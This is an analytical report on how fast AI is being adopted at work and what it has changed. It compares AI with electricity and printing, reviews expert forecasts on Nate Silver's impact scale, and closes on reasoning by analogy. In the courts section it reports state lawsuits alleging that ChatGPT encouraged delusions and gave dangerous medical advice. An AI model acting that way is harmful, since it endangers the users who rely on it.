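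People who expect a sharp break can answer that adoption before highly capable AI is no evidence about adoption after it. That may be true, but then current data cannot count against their view, just as it cannot count against the electricity comparison, which predicts a later surge. A fairer test would follow similar firms over time. If AI helps firms adopt it, the time between buying a system and reorganising around it should shrink with each generation of models, and should shrink first where firms need no one's permission. If firms take as long with much better models as they did with the early ones, the obstacles probably lie outside the technology.

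Even a large speed-up would not apply to everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the twentieth century's technological progress happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Legislatures and courts would still work at human speed. In the five years it took to pass a law, technology would change as much as it now does in fifty. The speed-up that shortened the delay seen with electricity would therefore widen the gap seen with printing between harm and the rules to address it.

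## How fast AI is spreading, and what it has changed so far

Estimates of AI use at work around 2026 range from 5% to 69%, depending mostly on whether researchers counted people, firms or hours. Hours may matter most for the comparison with electricity, because many American factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them.

### People, firms and hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming count people. Every quarter they survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, and they post the results on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. They ask workers a very plain question: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (The wording appears in the notes to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, their data series at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

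The US Census Bureau tracks AI use among firms by sending a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in the last two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The national results below come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own companies.

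| What the researchers counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | Paper of early 2026 | 69% |
| Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI for anything | August 2026 | 60.8% |
| American firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| American workers who use generative AI for their job | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| All American firms with employees | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
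| American working hours spent using generative AI | August 2026 | 5.3% |

Small firms explain much of the gap between the share of American workers who use AI and the share of firms that do. At the end of 2025, about 41% of workers and 18% of firms used it, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Most firms are small, so a count that weights every firm equally mostly reflects small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census answers by number of employees, which raised the firm share from 18% to 32% and closed 14 points of the 23-point gap. Some of the rest probably comes from employees who use a chatbot without telling the person who answers the survey for their firm.

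Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so an owner who used a chatbot for invoices could truthfully answer no. When the bureau began asking about any business function, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

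Payment data give a higher figure still. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers probably include a larger share of young technology firms than the country as a whole.

It isn't clear whether the share of workers using AI was still rising in 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* that it rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May, but it fell back to 40.5% in August. With about 3,500 workers in each round, chance would rarely move the figure by more than three points, so probably either some people stopped using AI or the August sample differed in a way that the survey's weights didn't correct. A real fall is less likely because the share of firms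 using AI rose from 20.6% to 23.2% over the same summer.

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed.

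The Census figures also allow a rough comparison with factory motors. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, before the second change of wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate is

$$\delta_3=\frac{\ln(0.246/0.754)-\ln(0.173/0.827)}{0.88\text{ years}}\approx 0.50\text{ a year}$$

Electric motors' share of factory power grew at about 0.15 a year. If AI adoption stays on its current curve, half of American firms will be using AI by about the end of 2028. But the same two data points fit a curve that levels off at 50% equally well, in which case adoption had already reached its midpoint and will soon slow.

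### How deeply people use it

People used generative AI for 5.3% of their working hours in August 2026 and estimated that it saved them 2.1% of all their working hours. If they were right, they got about 40% more done in an hour with AI than without it. Narayanan's earlier figures implied 25%. But workers can be badly wrong about this. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers using the tools of that spring thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

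Many people who use AI use it rarely. In February 2026 the polling firm Gallup found that half of American employees used AI at work but only 13% did so daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In a Census Bureau survey, 30% of workers who used AI for their jobs had not used it in the previous week (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

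For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. They describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but use exceeds 70% in only one out of six occupations and in no single task. People with the same job therefore often differ in whether they use it. Experienced users apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as people learn.

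Anthropic's Economic Index measures depth of use differently, by classifying conversations with the company's Claude models. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found over 3,000 distinct work tasks on its chat service, but the ten most common, mostly coding, made up 24% of conversations. Bick and colleagues doubt that anyone can infer users' occupations from such logs. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations, for example, are classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Some of those conversations could come from lawyers drafting contracts, but the classifier can't identify the user's occupation. The logs also exclude people who don't use AI.

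They are more useful for showing how people work with a model. In just over half of the conversations on Claude's chat service, people were learning, revising something or getting feedback. Companies that connect their own software to Claude mostly have it complete tasks by itself. A worker who asks a chatbot for feedback can keep the old routine, much as factories first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts. But a company that builds a model into its software has had to redesign at least one process. A July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that about one in five was delegating work to AI.

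### Computers and the internet at the same age

According to the *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from the first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. In earlier work, they found that about 39% of working-age adults used generative AI within two years. The internet had reached 20% two years after 1995, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three years.

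AI has spread quickly partly because computers and the internet were already widespread. Comparing its speed of adoption with that of earlier technologies also leaves out how much people use each one.

Measured by how much work it does, AI still seems to be at an early stage. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power seventeen years after Edison began selling electricity, while AI's share of working hours passed 5% in less than four years. Working hours and horsepower aren't directly comparable, but if gains depend on how much of the work a technology does, AI in 2026 is closer to electricity in 1900 than to electricity in the 1920s.

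### Productivity and the investment boom

If AI follows the pattern of electricity, firms will use it widely for years before productivity surges. American output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, after rising 1.9% the year before (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The bureau's average annual growth rate is also about 2.1% since 1947, and 1.5% for 2007 to 2019. Output per hour in factories grew by about 5.6% a year in the 1920s.

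US productivity growth varies too much for a single quarter to show much. The annualized rate was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third, with the last figure coming from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, found that output had grown faster than hours worked for several quarters and interpreted this as an emerging structural shift, with AI as one of several possible causes.

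If workers had used every hour they report saving with AI to produce more, output per hour would be about 2.1% higher than without it. Over the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is almost 0.6 percentage points a year, a useful gain but one that is hard to distinguish from other influences on productivity. But nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, although they expected it to add an average of 1.4% over the next three.

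The data so far support the prediction of a delay, but only weakly, since we would see the same figures if AI never raised productivity much.

Some of the growth that people credit to AI comes from building it. TechInformed reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made capital investments of $412 billion in 2025, equal to 1.31% of American GDP. Such spending adds to growth only when it increases. If it rose from 1.3% to 1.8% of GDP in a year, it would add half a point to growth, minus the amount spent on imported chips, even if no customer ever ran a model. The spending could also raise output per hour, because a data centre produces a lot with few workers.

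One way to separate the two effects is to look at industries that use AI heavily but don't build data centres, since construction can't easily explain their gains. A March 2026 working paper from the Atlanta Fed, also described by TechInformed, found gains in labour productivity and forecast that they would strengthen during the year, especially in finance and high-skill services. In manufacturing, productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 3.2% in the first, according to Quartz (2026).

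Electricity eventually sped up productivity growth in nearly every manufacturing industry. AI is already used that widely, but the data cannot yet show whether its productivity gains will be as broad.

### A J-curve in American factories

The best evidence of a J-curve for AI comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) used Census Bureau data on individual factories for 2017 and 2021, and found that factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. Their unfinished goods piled up, and they bought robots and cut workers. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

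A buildup of unfinished goods suggests that much of this dip was real disruption, not just investment that the statistics miss. Older businesses suffered most, and about a third of their losses came from dropping structured production management practices, such as tracking targets, while installing AI.

The size of the dip is much less certain than its existence. MIT's Sloan School of Management, in a summary of the study, reports that productivity fell by 1.3 percentage points in a simple comparison, and by up to about 60 points after a correction for the fact that firms expecting large benefits adopt first. The larger estimate depends heavily on that correction, which multiplies the simple one by more than forty. The later gains apply only to factories that survived. The data end before ChatGPT, so they describe machine vision and similar industrial systems, which are much harder to install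 than a chatbot.

The study supports the prediction that new firms gain first, at least in manufacturing. Yotzov and colleagues' survey is consistent with this, as it found more use of AI at younger firms. Electric factories built on empty sites pulled ahead because they were organised around electricity, but neither result shows that young firms are pulling ahead because they organised themselves around AI.

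### Jobs and pay

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the last six months. 95.7% reported no effect, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Tabarrok points out that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Large effects on employment by now would mean that AI was changing firms much faster than electricity did.

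Studies of individual workers are harder to reconcile. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers didn't, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after accounting for other changes at each firm.

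The Danish and American results can both be right, because a firm that stops hiring juniors need not cut anyone's pay, and the Danish surveys ended in 2024. The American result depends on knowing which occupations are exposed to AI. Bick and colleagues raise the serious objection that the usual exposure scores explain only 5 to 53% of the variation in actual use between occupations, and they think proxies built from chat logs are probably inaccurate. But random errors in measuring exposure would normally hide an effect, so they don't explain away the 13%. A better alternative explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring, which would have hit young programmers hardest even without AI.

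Workers' share of output was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. In the 1920s, by contrast, factory wages had risen sharply. The low share is poor evidence about AI, because the share had been falling since about 2000, and profits from an investment boom could lower it further even if no workers were replaced.

### Rewriting old software

Recent software projects already cast doubt on the prediction that reorganisation takes decades. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months.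 *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of this with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which means the project went three to seven times faster, with far less labour.

This matters beyond software companies because many banks and government offices run on old programs that still work and cost too much to replace, just as mill owners kept steam engines that still worked too well to scrap. If AI makes replacement cheap, it removes one of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity.

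Rewriting a program is an unusually favourable case, however. The old version defines what the new one should do, and programmers can test one against the other within minutes, which nobody can do with a new way of running a hospital. These are also projects that went well enough for people to write about them. The evidence contradicts a delay of decades for software, but we can't judge most other work until we see whether large firms have rebuilt their main operations by the mid-2030s.

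### How people make and trust knowledge

The first prediction from printing, that content multiplies when it becomes easier to produce, is coming true. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) studied about two million research papers posted before peer review. Scientists who started writing with language models then posted 24 to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Sophisticated prose had been a sign of a good paper, but among papers written with AI it became a sign of a weaker one, so readers lost a quick way to judge what to trust.

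More output has also moved the bottleneck in science to testing hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, whereas the *GenAI Adoption Tracker*'s 2.1% comes to about 50 minutes of a 40-hour week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. I would put more weight on the backlog finding than on the time saved, because the hours are the scientists' own estimates and Google, which sells AI, has a less obvious reason to advertise a growing backlog.

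Many early-career mathematicians saw AI as a threat to their careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), researchers at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, and the survey measures expectations, so it doesn't show how many will leave.

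Trust is a smaller problem in mathematics than in other fields, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Early readers of print had no such check, and most experimental scientists still don't. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses suggests that these scientists will need new ways to choose which ones to test, much as the Royal Society had to find ways to decide which printed claims to believe.

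### Churches, courts and regulators

If AI follows the pattern of printing, it should also cause an early conflict over authority. Religious leaders have responded early. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. It appeared in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Leo X's order that officials approve every new book came 65 years after Gutenberg's press. On 30 October 2026, Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. But AI threatens other people's authority more directly than the Pope's, and no movement comparable to Luther's has used it against a church.

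Courts have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, because lawyers are responsible for what they file. Larger disputes have followed. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. These cases are mainly about whether a product is safe, and partly about whom people should believe. The evidence gives some support to the prediction of an early conflict, though nothing yet resembles the Reformation.

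The prediction that general rules come long after the harm has not held up well so far for AI. Britain's copyright statute came 260 years after the printing press, but Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and let it return about a month later. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, about twenty months after the death of a 14-year-old user that led to a widely reported lawsuit.

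Governments can pass AI laws quickly but enforce them slowly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, and the United States still relies heavily on individual states to regulate AI. Regulators can also slow a technology down while they learn about it. In Utah, a pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets an AI prescribe acne treatments, but a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review each decision up to the 500th, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Even so, governments that already have regulators, courts and product law are clearly better equipped to regulate AI than Europe was to regulate printing in 1450.

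Nobody can yet test the prediction that AI's largest effects will be ones that no one named in advance, because we don't yet know what the largest effects are. The mathematicians provide one small hint. If most of them lowered their expectations within a couple of months, then even people who worked in the field and had good reason to think about its future did not see the change coming.

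## Expert forecasts that use electricity and printing as a scale

Some forecasters ask whether AI will matter as much as electricity or the printing press did, without assuming that it will spread in the same way. They use a scale from *On the Edge* (2024), a book in which the American statistician and writer Nate Silver ranked technologies by their broad effect on society.

### Silver's ten levels

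Silver modeled his Technological Richter Scale on the Richter scale for earthquakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the full definition in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and by Level 4 somebody is willing to pay for the invention. The table gives the six higher levels.

| Level | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
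| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

Each level on the logarithmic scale stands for ten times the impact of the one below, so the printing press counts for ten times as much as electricity. Silver doesn't name a measurable quantity that the factor of ten applies to. For earthquakes, seismologists can measure both ground movement, which is ten times as great at magnitude 7 as at magnitude 6, and the energy released, which is about 32 times as great.

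Individual rankings are easy to dispute. Silver puts nuclear weapons at Level 9 because they could destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who looked at how many parts of life a technology changes, put nuclear weapons in the lowest of their three classes, below electricity. Mowshowitz objects that Silver ranks the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, above the microwave oven, and respondents to Mowshowitz's online polls agreed with the objection.

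Ranking printing above electricity is also debatable, since economists have found no sign of printing's effect in national productivity figures. Silver's test for Level 9 is whether an invention unalterably changed the course of history, which favours technologies with religious and political effects. Printing has also had four centuries longer than electricity to have an effect.

### What the experts answered

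The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they recruited its 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy researchers. The panel also includes members of the American public and "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

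In the first survey, the institute asked how likely AI's net impact on society was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. On average, experts gave a 32% chance of Level 9 or above and the public gave 22%, with superforecasters in between.

Panelists who chose high levels often argued that AI differs from every earlier technology because it can help improve itself. Those who chose low levels expected shortages of energy, chips and the like to hold back everything else. One panelist compared this with the Suez Canal, where a delay costs more as world shipping grows.

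Murphy and colleagues' summary describes Level 9 as comparable to the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. But the examples in the question itself were agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution, so many panelists may not have thought about printing. Two who mentioned it drew opposite conclusions. One thought AI could rival the press by giving everyone intelligence, as the press had given them information. The other called AI an extension of the internet, which was itself an extension of the press, and used this to support a low forecast. The 32% is therefore evidence of whether experts expect something bigger than electricity, but hardly any evidence of whether they expect something like printing.

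The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave Level 8 a 35% probability, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%. Superforecasters gave similar probabilities of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The next table covers only people who answered both times. Its last column converts the rise in the mean level into a change in impact, assuming each level represents ten times the impact of the one below it.

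| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Implied change in impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 1.6 times |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 2.5 times |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 1.2 times |

The experts' forecasts moved mainly towards Level 8, the level that includes electricity. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share who considered Level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Across all the experts in each survey, the forecast chance of Level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from Level 7, which includes credit cards and social media, to Level 8. Of all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

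A mean of 8.06 makes it sound as if experts expect another electricity, but an average of levels gives little weight to the extremes. If electricity's impact is 1, Level 9 is 10 and Level 10 is 100, so the average impact that the experts' probabilities imply is

$$0.35\times 1+0.24\times 10+0.11\times 100\approx 14$$

The levels below 8 add almost nothing to the total. About 80% of it comes from the 11% chance of Level 10, so when estimating average impact, getting that 11% right matters much more than how the remaining probability is divided.

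The 11% chance of Level 10 by 2040 looks low beside another answer in the same survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as an AI on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, nearly twice the 11%.

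This comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages. But it suggests that many experts think such a system could exist for some time before it transforms the world, as people who favour the electricity comparison would expect. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds it hard to imagine AI reaching Level 9 without reaching Level 10 soon afterwards.

The panel's next two surveys were on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the institute's June and July 2026 survey about benefits. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. But most groups of forecasters expected average life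 satisfaction around the world to rise only from today's 5.4 out of 10 to 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. An economist might put such a future at Level 9, while someone who judges technologies by life satisfaction might put it much lower.

### Why the level is hard to interpret

Silver's scale ranks technologies by the size of their effects, not their speed, but the panel's answers also depend on speed because the question has a deadline. That deadline, the end of 2040, is 18 years after ChatGPT's release. Eighteen years after Edison began selling power, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories, and very few homes had electric light. Eighteen years after Gutenberg's press was running in Mainz, Luther's theses were still almost fifty years away.

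By this test, neither electricity nor printing would have reached its own level in time. An expert who puts AI at Level 8 by 2040 therefore predicts that it will match electricity's eventual impact much faster than electricity did, unless the expert starts counting from earlier computers. The panel's forecasts don't support the view that AI's transition will be as slow as electricity's.

The panelists disagreed about speed. Those who chose high levels pointed out that people have adopted AI faster than earlier technologies. One who chose a low level replied that computers took about 25 years to have much effect. Others thought fast adoption wouldn't be enough, because the higher levels also require changes in politics, regulation and culture.

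The word "net" also causes difficulty because the institute didn't explain how to count harm. If AI cured many diseases and also destabilised many governments, a panelist who subtracted the harm from the benefit might choose a low level, while one who counted every large change would choose a high one.

Events through 2040 cannot show which panelists were right. The institute told them that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", and it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of for accuracy, which it rewards on most of its other questions.

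The same survey shows how hard it is to write a broad question that researchers *can* score. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year, so it can check the answers by asking the panel then. But its report at first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic on an online forum pointed out that the panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability.

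Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a probability $p$. If it happens, the forecaster expects a share $a$ of the panel to call progress rapid, and if it doesn't, a share $b$ will still do so. The expected share is

$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

A forecaster who believes that $p$ is 20%, $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 10% should answer 24%. Another who believes that $p$ is 5%, $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20% should also answer about 24%, even though the first forecaster thinks rapid progress is four times as likely.

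By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. Some panelists had probably misread the question in the same way, so even the corrected figure is hard to interpret. The Richter scale question avoids this problem because panelists gave probabilities directly.

### How forecasters have done so far

The panel's shorter-term answers give some idea of how much to trust its members. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer and panel member Benjamin Todd, compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. It reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table combines Todd's results with the panel's original forecasts.

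| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | 10% chance by the end of 2027 (experts) | OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
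| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

The first three rows are about what AI can do. The forecasts for mathematics were far off. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

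Todd thinks he went wrong partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He also misread low test scores. If scores grow by a constant percentage, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just reached 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks. Both explanations are about trends in capability, and neither is a reason to expect courts or hospitals to change sooner.

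Revenue is better evidence of AI's effect on society, because it shows that people and firms are paying for AI. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers found extreme, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But a firm can spend a lot on AI without reorganising.

Only the last two rows of the table directly concern social change. Forecasters underestimated the share of work done with AI, but by less than two percentage points, and growth may since have paused. Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey put the share at 5.3% of working hours in August 2026, slightly below Todd's figure for the end of 2025. The share would have to more than triple in just over four years to reach the 18% that the median expert expects by 2030. Forecasters deserve little credit for being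 right about GDP and employment, because anyone who had expected nothing unusual would have been right too.

Todd's scoring also covers only a small selection of forecasts, so I wouldn't use it to rank groups of forecasters in general. The institute had held a larger contest in 2022, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

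Forecasts about politics and culture have gone wrong in a different way. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks more closely at the 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, such as one for a coalition of Christians. The surge was smaller than he had feared, and the internet did not divide that way. Nardo finds a similar pattern in *AI 2027*, whose technical forecasts are roughly on track. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

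In these examples, the technical forecasts held up fairly well, but several of the expected social changes were smaller than predicted or did not happen. The panel expected progress in mathematics to come later than it did, so moving its forecasts a few years earlier would have improved them. The same change would have made Kokotajlo's forecasts about propaganda and the internet worse. Most of these examples come from one forecaster and his colleagues, so they can't establish a general rule.

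## Why reasoning from analogy fails, and how to do it more carefully

Anyone who predicts AI's effects from the history of electricity or printing is making an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or a similar one. For example, electricity and AI both have uses across the whole economy, and electricity took about forty years to raise productivity much in American factories, so AI will plausibly take decades too.

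### When a resemblance supports a conclusion

The philosopher Thomas Reid used an argument of this form in 1785 to suggest that other planets might have living inhabitants, because those planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. These similarities are real, but Reid had no evidence that moons or rotation made the Earth habitable, so they give very little reason to expect life on Mars.

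In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy as a table with one column for each case. Similarities run across the columns, and causal relations run down each column from the known properties of a case to the feature that interests us. Reid's argument included several similarities but no causes. *By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha, 2009) proposes that a good argument from analogy must state a clear relationship that can be generalised. So a shared property supports a forecast only if it helped to produce the effect in the first case.

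Judges reason this way when they apply precedents. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who became ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift looks more like a crane than like a bottle, but liability depended on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the injured person could inspect the product, not on physical resemblance.

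A printing press and a language model both produce text, but that likeness is superficial. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things, whether or not those things are alike. In Germany around 1520, many competing printers could copy a pamphlet faster than any ruler could suppress it. A forecaster who expects AI to cause a similar conflict should say what corresponds to those printers, especially since a few large companies run the most popular models.

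Differences between two cases matter in the same way as similarities. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is what we know about the first case but not yet about the second. The next table applies his terms to the long delay in American factories.

| Electricity in factories | AI in organisations | Keynes's term |
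|---|---|---|
| Old mills worked too well to scrap | Many firms rely on old programs and routines that still work | Positive |
| Power was expensive until about 1914 | Most offices already have computers and the internet | Negative |
| Owners could usually install motors without a regulator's approval | Hospitals and banks need approval for many uses | Negative |
| Few engineers knew how to design an electric factory | AI may be able to supply some of the missing knowledge | Neutral |

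Of the two differences, cheap access should shorten AI's delay and regulation should lengthen it, so counting the rows doesn't tell us how long the delay will be. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formula, so a forecaster has to know the facts of both cases. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, adds that people typically use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. If so, as direct evidence about AI comes in, forecasters should rely less on comparisons with electricity and printing.

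### How forecasters end up with the wrong case

With only one case, a forecaster can't separate causes from coincidences. The causes of the productivity surge in American factories appeared together, so more detail about those factories would not fully separate them. Evidence from other countries can help. The lack of a clear productivity bonus in Europe and Japan suggests that electricity alone may not be enough to produce one.

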